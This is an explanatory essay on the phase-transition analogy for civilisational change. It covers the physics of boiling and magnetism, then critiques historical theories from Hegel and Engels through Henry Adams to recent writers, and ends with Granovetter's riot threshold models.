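# Phase transitions as a model of civilisational change

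## What a phase transition is and what is claimed of history

The phase-transition model of civilisational change is the view that history consists of a few long periods with stable dynamics, separated by brief shifts into a different state. The name comes from physics, where a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale properties when some condition acting on it passes a threshold, as when water turns to steam. Writers who hold the view treat the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution as phase transitions. In their account, economies grew in much the same way for a very long time while some underlying condition slowly changed, and then within a comparatively short time they began to grow in another way. Some add that another shift may be close.

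The idea has several roots. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Engels used boiling water as an example of sudden change. Sociologists later built models in which people act once enough others have acted. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into "growth modes", periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Used loosely, "phase transition" means little more than "big change". In physics it means much more, and the argument about history depends on how much of that extra meaning also applies to societies.

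Physicists find transitions easier to define than phases. Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 9*, a set of Harvard notes on statistical mechanics, calls a phase a state of matter whose properties vary smoothly with conditions such as pressure and temperature. Schwartz then gives up on defining "liquid" or "gas" more sharply and studies the boundaries between phases instead. Two quantities describe a transition. The control parameter is the condition whose gradual change causes the transition, such as temperature. The order parameter is the measured quantity that shows which phase the system is in, such as density for water and steam. Anyone who claims a phase transition in history should be able to name both. The growth rate of the economy is a common choice of order parameter, while population density and the stock of useful knowledge are candidates for the control parameter.

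### Boiling water

At sea-level pressure, a pan of water on a stove warms steadily to 100 °C and then stays at that temperature until all the liquid has boiled away. The heat that flows in during boiling, called latent heat, separates the molecules instead of warming the water. By Schwartz's figures, vaporising a mole of water (about 18 grams) takes roughly 44 kilojoules, nearly six times the 7.5 kilojoules needed to heat it from freezing point to boiling point. The density drops from that of the liquid to that of the vapour without taking any value in between. *Thermodynamics lecture 12. Phase change*, a set of Oxford slides, gives the increase in volume as about a thousandfold. A transition in which the order parameter, here density, jumps like this is called a first-order transition.

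The jump occurs because water settles in whichever phase has the lower free energy per molecule at a given temperature and pressure. Free energy combines energy with entropy (roughly, disorder). As the temperature rises, the free energies of liquid and vapour both fall smoothly, but the vapour's falls faster because vapour has more entropy. The two curves cross at 100 °C, and above that temperature vapour is the stable phase, though nothing unusual happens to either phase at the crossing.

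It need not settle there at once. A bubble of vapour inside the liquid has a surface, and a surface costs energy. For a bubble of radius R the change in free energy is

ΔF = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³Δf

where σ is the cost per unit of surface and Δf the gain per unit of volume from having vapour there instead of liquid. For small R the surface term wins, so small bubbles shrink. Only a bubble larger than the critical radius, 2σ/Δf, grows by itself, and to reach that size it must get over a barrier of 16πσ³/3(Δf)². This process is nucleation. In the general treatment in the course notes *Dynamics of first order phase transitions*, the rate at which such bubbles form falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. The effect is enormous. Close to the boiling point Δf is small, and halving it quadruples the barrier. If the barrier was 20 units of thermal energy and becomes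 80, the rate drops by a factor of about 10²⁶.

Very clean water in a smooth vessel can therefore stay liquid well above 100 °C. This superheated water is metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances even though a more stable state exists. A scratch or a speck of dust lowers the barrier and the water boils, sometimes violently. So once the water is hot enough to boil, when it starts depends largely on chance. If societies change in this way, a historian could correctly identify the underlying condition and still be unable to explain why the change came when it did rather than three centuries later.

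Metastability works in both directions, since vapour can also stay vapour some way below 100 °C. Boiling and condensation then happen at different temperatures, and this gap is called hysteresis. Because of it, reversing the cause may not reverse the change until the cause has gone back well past the point where the change began.

### The magnet

A heated iron magnet behaves differently. Its magnetism weakens gradually and reaches zero at 1043 K, without a jump. The simplest account treats every atom as a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up or down. The order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average over all spins, which is 1 if all point up and 0 if they point at random. Tong (2017), in *Statistical Field Theory*, derives the behaviour of m with a shortcut known as mean-field theory, in which every spin responds to the average of the others and not to its actual neighbours. Without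 an outside magnetic field the result is

m = tanh(m Tc/T)

where T is the temperature, Tc the critical temperature and tanh an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

The equation is easiest to read as a loop in which the present alignment of the spins goes in on the right and the alignment they adopt in response comes out. At T = 0.9 Tc, a fully aligned magnet (m = 1) goes to 0.80, then 0.71, then 0.66, and settles at about 0.53, where the alignment sustains itself. At T = 1.1 Tc, the same start gives 0.72, 0.58, 0.48 and so on down to zero. The ratio Tc/T acts as the strength of the feedback, and some alignment survives only when that ratio is above 1.

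Between those cases m changes without a break. It is 0.96 at half the critical temperature (Tc), 0.53 at 0.9 Tc, 0.17 at 0.99 Tc, and zero from Tc upwards. The curve falls more and more steeply as it nears Tc, then lies flat. The transition is called continuous because m has a sharp bend at Tc but no jump. According to the Oxford slides, such transitions have no latent heat and no metastable phases, so they also lack the usual source of hysteresis.

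The same magnet can produce a jump if something else varies. Hold the temperature at 0.9 Tc and apply an outside field B, so that the equation becomes m = tanh((B + m Tc)/T). As the field swings from slightly negative to slightly positive, the state of lowest free energy switches from m = −0.53 to m = +0.53, a first-order transition. A magnet that already points up does not follow immediately when the field turns against it. Working the equation through, the upward state survives until the opposing field reaches about 0.02 Tc, at which point m falls from 0.32 to −0.59, and an equally strong field in the other direction is necessary to bring it back. For any field between those limits both states are possible, and the past of the magnet decides which one an observer finds. (Real magnets usually flip sooner, by nucleation, which mean-field theory leaves out.)

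Tong describes the mean-field step as closer to a guess than an approximation. It fails completely for spins along a line, where it predicts a transition that does not occur. In two or three dimensions it gets the general picture right but the details near Tc wrong. It becomes more accurate as each spin has more neighbours. Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on how the parts are connected, as well as on how strongly they influence each other. This is awkward for a model of society, because who influenced whom in the Neolithic is mostly unknown.

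Near a continuous transition, systems with quite different ingredients follow the same mathematical laws. Physicists call this universality, and it is a respectable reason for applying the idea of a phase transition beyond magnets and steam. Schwartz reproduces data for several substances that fall on one curve when each is measured relative to its own critical values. But universality holds only for continuous transitions, and only among systems that share certain features, chiefly their dimension and symmetries. It does not support comparing history to boiling water, because boiling is a first-order transition.

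### A way round the jump, and the effect of size

Two further facts about matter bear directly on history. One is that the line between liquid and vapour ends. At higher pressure water boils at a higher temperature, and the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks until it disappears at the critical point, about 374 °C and 22 megapascals (218 atmospheres). If cold liquid water is compressed beyond 22 megapascals, heated past 374 °C, allowed to return to atmospheric pressure, and then cooled to 150 °C, it becomes ordinary steam without ever boiling. Its density changes smoothly throughout and ends far lower than it began.

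So two states as different as water and steam can be connected by a path with no jump, even though other paths between them have one. Tong explains that no such gradual path exists between ice and liquid water, because a crystal has a regular structure that a liquid lacks. This is a difference in symmetry, and a symmetry is either present or absent. Liquid and vapour have the same symmetry. A historian who points out how different foragers are from factory workers has shown that the end states differ, but not that the change between them was abrupt. It is far from clear what in a society would correspond to symmetry and rule out a gradual route.

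The other fact is that, strictly speaking, no phase transition can occur in a finite system, as Kadanoff (2009) insists in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. The point was once so contentious that Hendrik Kramers, chairing a meeting in 1937, put it to a vote. All the large-scale properties of a system follow from a sum with one smooth term for each arrangement of its parts. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a true break requires infinitely many parts. In a finite magnet, the jump becomes a slope that steepens as the number of spins grows.

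Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) take a less strict view in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*. They argue that real systems are finite, and that a large one can properly be said to have phase transitions if its behaviour approaches that of the infinite system as its size increases. This seems the more useful standard for history. The sensible test is whether a change was short compared with the periods before and after it, so the Industrial Revolution should not be dismissed as a candidate just because it took decades.

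The number of parts still matters, because random variation shrinks only slowly as parts are added. For N independent parts, the relative variation is about 1/√N. For the roughly 10²³ molecules in a spoonful of water, that is a few trillionths. If the parts of civilisation are some 200 states, it is about 7 per cent, and any threshold among them will look blurred even if the mechanism is exactly as described.

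### Three shapes of growth

Much of the historical evidence concerns economic output and population, so the question becomes how these grow. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each year, which makes its doubling time constant. At 2 per cent a year, 100 becomes 200 after about 35 years, 400 after about 70 and 800 after about 105.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage growth rate rises with the level. Suppose a quantity starts at 100, growing at 0.5 per cent a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever the quantity does. The level after t years is 100/(1 − t/200). It reaches 200 after 100 years, 400 after 150 and 800 after 175, and it approaches infinity as t approaches 200. No real quantity can become infinite, so a process that has followed such a curve must eventually stop following it.

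Unlike either of these curves, the phase-transition model describes exponential growth at one rate, then a short break, then exponential growth at another rate. The growth rate of output jumps at the break, but the level of output does not. The table gives invented figures for the number of years each doubling takes.

| Doubling | One exponential | Two exponentials with a break | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
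| 100 to 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 to 400 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 to 800 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 100 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 6.25 |

Complete records would clearly distinguish the last two columns, but they are easy to confuse when there are only a handful of rough estimates, because both contain a long slow stretch followed by a fast one. They imply different causes, however. In the hyperbolic column, a single process ran throughout, and the apparent revolution is the part of the curve where acceleration becomes visible.

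### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for thinking about civilisation in this way runs as follows.

1. A few brief shifts separate long steady periods of history.
2. A threshold mechanism caused those shifts.
3. The record of past shifts shows how soon the next may come and how large it may be.
4. Some present technology is nearing such a threshold.
5. Planning should therefore allow for change that is abrupt, hard to foresee and hard to reverse.

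A person can accept some of these premises without the others, though people often accept or reject them as a package. A forecaster can extrapolate from the dates of earlier shifts (premise 3) without knowing what caused them. Someone who studies one technology closely may conclude that it is near a threshold (premise 4) without any interest in the Neolithic. Either approach could lead to the advice in premise 5, and a cautious planner might follow that advice on weaker grounds than either.

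Premise 1 is a claim about the shape of the historical record. It would be wrong if growth rates kept rising within the supposedly steady periods, as on a hyperbolic curve, or if the shifts lasted about as long as the periods they separate. It would also be doubtful if the breaks moved whenever scholars revised their estimates or chose a different indicator.

A clean break in the record would not settle premise 2, because a sudden outside shock large enough to account for the result can produce one without any threshold. At a threshold, a small further change in the control parameter has a disproportionately large effect, because feedback among the parts drives the rest of the change. Many writers speak here of a tipping point, a threshold past which feedback moves a system to another stable state. That concept is broader than a phase transition and probably safer to apply to societies. Evidence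 against a threshold would include societies that remained in the intermediate conditions without difficulty, or effects that stayed proportional to their causes. In a laboratory, an experimenter sets the control parameter, but a society changes its own population density and stock of knowledge, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A control parameter that a historian picks only after seeing when the change came also explains very little.

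The physics does not support premise 3. Ice melts at 0 °C and absorbs 6 kilojoules per mole, while water boils at 100 °C and absorbs about seven times as much. No one could have worked out the second pair of numbers from the first. Earlier transitions can be a guide to later ones only if the historical cases themselves show a regularity. The premise fails if there are too few cases to reveal one, or if they are too different to belong in one series.

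Premise 4 requires a quantity that someone can measure now, a reason to think that a threshold exists, and some estimate of how far away it is. The premise would fail if the feedback proved too weak to sustain itself. It could also fail because crossing a threshold need not lead to acceleration. In *Over the Edge of Chaos*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) apply the language of phase transitions to artificial intelligence and suggest that performance might instead level off or become unstable once complexity exceeds a critical value. Knowing which outcome to expect would require a model of the particular technology, because the analogy alone cannot settle it.

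Premise 5 combines three properties that do not always occur together in matter. Abruptness and hysteresis belong to first-order transitions, while warning signs are mostly a feature of continuous ones. As a magnet nears Tc, for example, it responds more strongly to small disturbances and recovers from them more slowly. Hagstrom and Levin, who compare tipping points in complex systems with transitions in physics, find this mismatch paradoxical, since many tipping points look first-order while many of the proposed early-warning indicators come from the continuous case. They try to reconcile the two through metastable states and the limit at which such a state ceases to exist. A system pushed all the way to that limit may well show warning signs, but one that nucleates earlier may show none. Evidence that warning signs reliably precede civilisational shifts, or that these shifts unfold slowly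 enough for ordinary adjustment, would therefore weaken the premise considerably. Hysteresis means that conditions must move back further to reverse a transition, but reversal is still possible, as when steam cools far enough to condense. A claim that some future state of civilisation would be permanent therefore needs its own argument.

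## The analogy in theories of history since Hegel

Writers compared history with freezing and boiling well before physicists could explain either. Hegel took the comparison to show that some changes cannot be gradual, some Marxists used it to argue for revolution, and Henry Adams used it to calculate the year in which human thought would reach its limit. More recent writers use it to describe a crisis in their own time. In each case, the analogy is useful only if the physics adds something to what the historical evidence already supports.

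### Hegel and Engels

The general idea goes back to Hegel's *Science of Logic* (1812–1816). Hegel held that a thing's quantity can change within a certain range while its quality, the kind of thing it is, stays the same. At the end of that range, a further small change in quantity produces a new quality, which has its own range. He called a series of such points a nodal line, with gradual change between the points and a leap at each one.

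He also rejected the idea that a change can be explained by how gradually it came about. He argued that a thing remains of the old kind until it reaches a nodal point, so the slow approach to that point does not explain the new kind. One of his examples is water, which turns hard all at once when it freezes instead of thickening like porridge. He also knew that undisturbed water can stay liquid at freezing point until a slight shock turns it solid. In his political example, a constitution that suits a small state may fail once the state's territory and population have grown.

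This describes freezing well, but Hegel derived the leap from the concepts of quality and quantity, whereas physicists regard it as a fact about particular substances under particular conditions. McTaggart (1910), although an admirer of Hegel, dismissed the whole treatment of the subject as invalid in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*. The political example has a simpler weakness, which is that Hegel gave no reason why a constitution should fail at one particular size rather than work a little worse with every added province.

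Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, turned the nodal line into a law of nature and society, by which quantity changes into quality. The best-known statement of the law is in *Anti-Dühring*, his 1877 polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who had ridiculed Marx for relying on Hegel. Engels's standard example is water, which freezes or boils although only its temperature has changed. He adds examples from economics, chemistry and war that have little in common.

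The economic case is Marx's claim that a sum of money becomes capital only above a certain minimum. Suppose a labourer takes eight hours a day to produce the value of his own wages and works another four for his employer. An employer with two labourers gains the value of eight hours' work a day, enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and put half the surplus back into the business, he needs eight labourers, and he counts as a capitalist only then. The arithmetic is right, but the threshold comes from Marx's definition of a capitalist. With seven labourers the employer would live a little worse or expand a little more slowly, and nothing in the business changes abruptly when he hires the eighth.

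Engels's example from chemistry is the series of fatty acids, in which each acid has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the one before. The acids are distinct substances only because atoms come in whole numbers. The boiling points he gives rise fairly evenly (100, 118, 140, 162 and 175 °C), with no threshold.

The military case comes from Napoleon, who compared his disciplined but poorly mounted cavalry with the Mamelukes of Egypt, who were superb riders without discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and 100 were equal to 100. But 300 Frenchmen generally beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 always beat 1,500. This is the most promising of Engels's cases as a model of society, because it has a growing quantity (the size of the force) and a cause (discipline, which helps only in formation). Yet in these figures the balance shifts steadily. One Mameluke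 was worth more than one and a half Frenchmen in a skirmish, exactly one in a fight of a hundred a side, and less than two-thirds of one in a large battle. The winner changes at about a hundred a side because the two forces are equal at that size, and any advantage that grows with numbers will produce such a point somewhere.

In his unfinished *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels went further and described most physical constants as names for nodal points. His list includes the current needed to make a platinum wire glow, although the glow strengthens smoothly and the apparent threshold reflects the limits of human vision. It also includes the critical point of a gas, an odd choice because the abrupt change between liquid and gas disappears there, as the Irish chemist Thomas Andrews had shown with carbon dioxide in 1869.

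Engels complained that Dühring had made Marx deduce the minimum of capital from Hegel's law, when Marx had first established the minimum and then remarked that it confirmed the law. If so, the economic argument does not depend on the comparison with water. Stalin later quoted Engels on water in *Dialectical and Historical Materialism* (1938) and inferred that capitalism could give way to socialism only through revolution, never through reforms. His conclusion does depend on the analogy, which fails even for water, since liquid can become vapour gradually.

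### Henry Adams and the rule of phase

The most ambitious use of the comparison is "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay by the American historian Henry Adams. He dated it 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, at the end of *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

The title refers to a rule that the Yale physicist Willard Gibbs had published in the 1870s. For substances in equilibrium it can be written

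F = C − P + 2

where C is the number of independent components, P the number of phases present, and F the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary without making a phase disappear. Pure water has one component. Liquid alone leaves two conditions free. Liquid with steam leaves one, so fixing the pressure also fixes the boiling point. Ice, liquid and vapour together leave none, and they coexist only at 0.01 °C and about 0.006 atmospheres. The rule is about which phases can exist side by side. Time does not appear in it, so it gives no information about how long a phase lasts or which phase comes next.

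Adams conceded at the outset that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History". Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor* says that Adams took Gibbs's phase rule to mean that a substance passes directly from one phase to another, with no indeterminate state in between. Adams already leaned towards sudden change. A family of fossil fish that seemed never to have evolved had made him doubt Darwin's account of gradual evolution, and he had failed to find orderly sequences in medieval history while teaching at Harvard.

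The word "phase" made the borrowing easier because it can mean either a state of matter or a stage in a fixed sequence, such as a phase of the moon. States of matter have no fixed order, since liquid water may either freeze or boil. Adams needed a sequence and found one in Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who had divided the history of thought into theological, metaphysical and positive stages. He treated Comte's stages like ice, water and steam.

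Adams treated human thought as a substance that flows like a current and changes phase at critical points. He replaced pressure with attraction, the pull that nature's forces exert on the mind as people learn to use them, and temperature with acceleration. He kept volume, but none of the three has a unit in his scheme. His Religious Phase began with the earliest human thought and ended around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes gave thought a new direction. A Mechanical Phase followed, then an Electric Phase, and finally an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the medium physicists had supposed light travels through.

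Adams needed a law of acceleration to date these phases. He first tried gravity and compared thought with the comet of 1843, which fell towards the Sun, swung round it within hours and flew off again. But the comet gained speed far too slowly to match the growth in power at society's command, which he estimated had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. He turned instead to what he called the electric law of squares, under which each phase's average motion is the square of the previous phase's. Starting from an arbitrary 6, this gives 36 for the Religious Phase and 1,296 for the Mechanical.

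Applied to time, the rule works in reverse, and each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams gives as about 17.5, though it is closer to 17.3. Either figure ends the phase in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last the square root of that, about four years, and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams left open whether thought would then settle into a long stationary period or people would gain control of natural forces on a cosmic scale.

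Adams knew that his dates for the Mechanical Phase were debatable. He suggested that it might have ended by about 1870, with the invention of the dynamo, or might last another century, in which case the series would end around 2025. The table applies his rule to these dates and to two other starting dates within the range he allowed for the change.

| Mechanical Phase | Length in years | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
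|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 | 2020 | 2024 |
| 1600–1870 | 270 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1500–1900 | 400 | 1920 | 1924 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 | 1914 | 1918 |

Moving the start by two centuries shifts the final date by only about six years, because taking the square root shrinks the difference. Moving the end shifts the final date almost year for year. Adams called the effect of an extra century negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase (it gains about four months) but not of its date. With the 1870 ending, which he took seriously, thought would already have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote. His forecast therefore amounts to adding about twenty years to a closing date he chose by judgement.

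The formula is no better founded. Adams said openly that he adopted the law of squares for convenience. No law of electricity squares one period to give the next. The force between two charges falls with the square of the distance, just as gravity does, so switching from the comet to electricity did not help him justify the formula. Ten doublings in a century, if they came evenly, would be exponential growth with a doubling time of ten years, which implies no phases. He mentions several measurable quantities, such as coal output and horsepower, but uses none of them to calculate the dates.

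A deeper fault is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the Electric Phase would last five years and end in 1905 if calculated in months, but would last 1.73 centuries and end in 2073 if calculated in centuries. The series also never ends, because the phases of 17.3 and 4.2 years are followed by phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and none is ever shorter than one year. Thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams stopped dating phases at the ether, which Einstein had made superfluous in 1905. Adams's general list of phases continues past the ether to space and pure mathematics.

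Adams presented all this as a guess, made partly for amusement, and left physicists to find the real values. He seems to have believed in the general picture, however, and Brooks described him as "intensely serious" about his philosophy. Hatch's comparison of Adams with the inventor Nikola Tesla suggests that the physics did little to determine that picture. In a magazine article of 1900, Tesla also treated humanity as a moving mass, with an energy equal to half the mass times the square of its velocity. But he had no rule of phase, and he expected engineers to capture far more of the Sun's energy, whereas Adams thought society had nearly exhausted the energy it could use. Tesla concluded that food, peace and work would increase human energy.

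### Teilhard, van der Leeuw and Ahmed

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, used changes of state as a model for all of evolution. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published posthumously in 1955, he argued that consciousness grows as matter becomes more complex, and that at certain critical points this growth produces something different in kind. He placed the origin of life at one such point and the origin of reflective thought at another. He compared the ape that became human to water at boiling point that receives a few more calories. He expected the noosphere, the layer of thinking beings around the Earth, to draw together until it passed a last critical point, which he called Omega.

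Humans differ much less from apes in anatomy than in what they can do, and the comparison with boiling suggests how this could happen, since a small further cause can have a large effect. This makes a threshold in the brain conceivable but is not evidence for one. Teilhard had no measure of consciousness that could show a jump, and brain size, which fossils do record, grew over more than two million years. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the English translation in 1961, objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "tension" as metaphors while relying on the authority of their scientific meanings. Teilhard's forecast that all minds will unite at Omega is even weaker, because two past critical points do not imply a third, and the idea owes more to Christian doctrine than to the physics of boiling.

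The archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw proposes a mechanism that someone could in principle investigate. In *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point*, a chapter of a 2020 book, he names three great tipping points in human history: the mastery of matter, which took a couple of million years, the harnessing of fossil energy, which took about two centuries, and the present change in how people handle information. He attributes them to a loop in which people gain knowledge by solving problems, and that knowledge lets them process more information and notice new problems. Solving the new problems involves more people, and larger groups have more problems to solve.

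For most of history, Van der Leeuw argues, human learning kept this loop slow. Writing separated information from the speaker, and the telegraph turned it into electrical signals, but people still did the processing. Digital machines now do part of the processing without people. Van der Leeuw repeats a rough estimate by the journalist Thomas Friedman that technologies are replaced every five or six years, while people need up to fifteen years to adapt. He fears that the gap will make societies unpredictable.

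The loop improves on an attraction without units, but as described it contains no threshold. Each step strengthens the next, which by itself produces steady acceleration, and van der Leeuw would need to show why the loop should produce three tipping points rather than one long curve. Two graphs in *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point* illustrate the problem. Both show computing power under Moore's law, the observation that it doubles about every eighteen months. On a scale where each doubling takes equal space, the growth is close to a straight line, but on an ordinary scale it seems to explode after about 2006. Exponential growth plotted this way always seems to explode shortly before the graph ends, whatever the final year.

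The journalist and systems theorist Nafeez Ahmed makes the fullest recent use of the vocabulary of phase transitions. In *"Planetary phase shift" as a new systems framework* (2024), he argues that humanity has reached an unprecedented turning point, and he combines phase transitions with the ecologist C. S. Holling's adaptive cycle. In Holling's cycle, a young forest grows quickly, then matures into a dense and efficient but less resilient state. A disturbance such as a fire breaks it down and releases its stored material, and a new mix of species takes hold.

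Ahmed places industrial civilisation in the last two of these stages, release and reorganisation. His preprint, *'Global Phase Shift' as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*, describes simultaneous phase transitions in energy, transport, food, information and materials as fossil fuels decline over about two decades. These may end in collapse or in an ecological civilisation of great abundance, depending on whether politics, culture and values adapt. In a passage that appears in the P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization*, he writes that renewal would bring a "completely new system phase". Some details of the preprint may have changed, because Ahmed reports in *The Planetary Phase Shift* that he revised the paper several times in response to reviewers.

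The draft defines a phase transition as "a fundamental reordering of the system under external pressures", with an uncertain outcome and new rules and properties. That would cover almost any upheaval, since it requires neither a threshold nor a measured quantity that shows which phase the system is in. The definition also fits awkwardly with the adaptive cycle, in which a forest moves from stage to stage partly because of its own ageing. Regrowth then starts the cycle again, whereas steam remains steam for as long as it is hot enough.

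Ahmed's claims about single sectors can be tested, for example by checking how fast new energy sources displace fossil fuels. The claim about civilisation as a whole is much harder to refute, because collapse and renewal would both confirm it. Only a long continuation of the present order would count against it. Stephanie Wakefield, whom the draft mentions, takes a more modest approach and uses the adaptive cycle as a "heuristic device". Ahmed treats the cycle as a description of physical processes at every scale from cells to societies.

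### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The British philosopher Mary Hesse supplied the usual vocabulary for judging such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). The positive analogy is the set of properties that two things share, the negative analogy is the set that differ, and the neutral analogy is the set not yet known to be shared or different. Her example is a gas pictured as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Motion and collision belong to the positive analogy, and colour to the negative, since molecules have none. Researchers concentrate on the neutral analogy, using the familiar case as a guide to what to look for in the unfamiliar one.

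Hesse also separates the resemblance between two things from the causal connections within each. A long list of shared features supports no conclusion about a further feature if they have nothing to do with it. Paul Bartha, a Canadian philosopher, builds on this in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He asks for a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. He also asks for some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, so the two cases must not differ in any way critical to that connection.

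Most of the theories described above fail the first of these requirements. Their positive analogy is that history has long quiet periods and short turbulent ones. Water boils because the free energy of vapour falls below that of liquid, and the change is sudden because the molecules attract one another. Quiet periods are not a cause of boiling, so an argument from water to society has to identify something in society that corresponds to the actual causes. The table shows how far the likeness goes.

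| Feature | In water or a magnet | In a society | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Molecules attract; spins align with their neighbours | People imitate, trade and compete | Positive, in outline |
| Order parameter | Density or magnetisation, measured directly | Perhaps economic growth or energy use, often estimated from sparse records | Neutral |
| Control parameter | Temperature or pressure, set from outside | Perhaps population density or knowledge, which the society itself changes | Partly negative |
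| Units | Identical and extremely numerous | Unlike one another and far fewer | Negative |
| Equilibrium | The phase with the lowest free energy is stable | Energy flows through constantly, and no known quantity settles which state is stable | Negative |
| Repeatability | As many trials as anyone likes | Farming began independently in several regions; industrialisation spread largely by imitation | Mostly negative |
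| Foresight | None | People may see a threshold coming and react | Negative |

Some of these differences weaken the analogy more than others. Matter far from equilibrium can also have sharp thresholds. A layer of fluid heated gently from below stays still, but it begins to turn over in regular rolls once the temperature difference across it passes a certain value. The chemist Ilya Prigogine and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein modelled social change on cases like this. But a society out of equilibrium lacks the simple rule that the phase with the lower free energy is the stable one, so a theorist must supply another reason why one way of life replaces another.

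Differences among the units do not necessarily remove a threshold, but they can break it up. In model magnets, if the spins differ only a little in how readily they flip, most of them flip together. If they differ a lot, they flip in many small groups, and the large jump disappears. Historians may be able to establish, for some cases, whether the households or states of a period were alike enough to change together.

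The most serious difference is that people, unlike molecules, can foresee a threshold and act on it. The economist Paul Krugman modelled one possible result in 1979. In his model, a government holds its exchange rate steady by selling foreign currency from a reserve that slowly shrinks. Traders who can see that the reserve will run out buy everything that remains in one rush, while it is still substantial, so the collapse comes sooner and more abruptly than it would have through the slow drain alone. Foresight can also delay a crisis, as when a government sees the danger and borrows more currency in time. A public forecast can therefore move the threshold it describes. This matters more for transitions that people expect today than for the beginning of farming, since the first farmers can hardly have foreseen an agricultural civilisation.

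Defenders of the analogy can grant nearly all of this. They reply that an analogy may suggest a hypothesis without proving it, and that the hypothesis then needs its own evidence. Hesse wrote a dialogue about a similar disagreement, in which a follower of the physicist Norman Campbell maintains that models help extend theories to new phenomena, and a follower of Pierre Duhem answers that a finished theory can do without them. Researchers can also apply the mathematics in another field without the physics, as with catastrophe theory, which classifies how smoothly changing causes produce sudden jumps.

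The reply is fair, but it applies only to comparisons that suggest something definite. Adams met that condition, because he gave a date that could be wrong. The neutral analogy contains better candidates, and hysteresis is probably the most useful. Suppose that rising population density pushed foragers into farming, and that the change resembled boiling. Farmers whose numbers later fell should then have kept farming well below the density at which their ancestors began. If they stopped at about the same density, the comparison with boiling would fail on a substantive point, although a comparison with a continuous transition might survive. The phrase "agricultural revolution" would not lead anyone to look for a difference between the densities at which farming began and ended.

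## Models in which a society crosses a threshold

Premise 2, that a threshold mechanism caused the great shifts in history, requires some way for people who decide separately to change all at once. Social scientists have built many models in which this happens. In the simplest, people face one yes-or-no decision and watch what others do. More elaborate models describe a whole economy over centuries.

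### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Joining becomes safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, and people differ in how much safety they want. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. This brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

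If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

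The calculation works for any mixture of thresholds. If r is the share of the crowd rioting, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below r. The riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. Solving the equation gives less than one rioter on average for a standard deviation of 10, about four for 12, and almost everyone for 12.3.

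Here a gradual cause does have an abrupt effect. Below the critical spread, the riot stops growing at a handful of people. At the critical spread that stopping point disappears, and the riot grows until nearly everyone has joined. A magnet loses its upward state in the same way when the opposing field becomes strong enough. Granovetter admitted that the mathematics has no obvious sociological counterpart, since nobody in the crowd would notice that opinions had become slightly more varied.

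Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent contain one person who would start but nobody who would join a single rioter. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city. Granovetter used this to reinterpret the sociologist Seymour Spilerman's finding that the size of a city's black population was the best predictor of its racial disorders in the 1960s. If each incident has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one incident has a 10 per cent chance of a large riot and a city with ten has a 65 per cent chance, even if their residents are equally inclined to riot. Similarly, a bubble is more likely to form in a larger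 volume of superheated water because there are more places where it can start.

The extreme sensitivity of the first example comes partly from its rigid rules. When Granovetter ran simulations in which friends had more influence than strangers, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds, and so more predictable. In the second crowd, for example, one person who joined on a whim would bridge the gap and set off everyone else.

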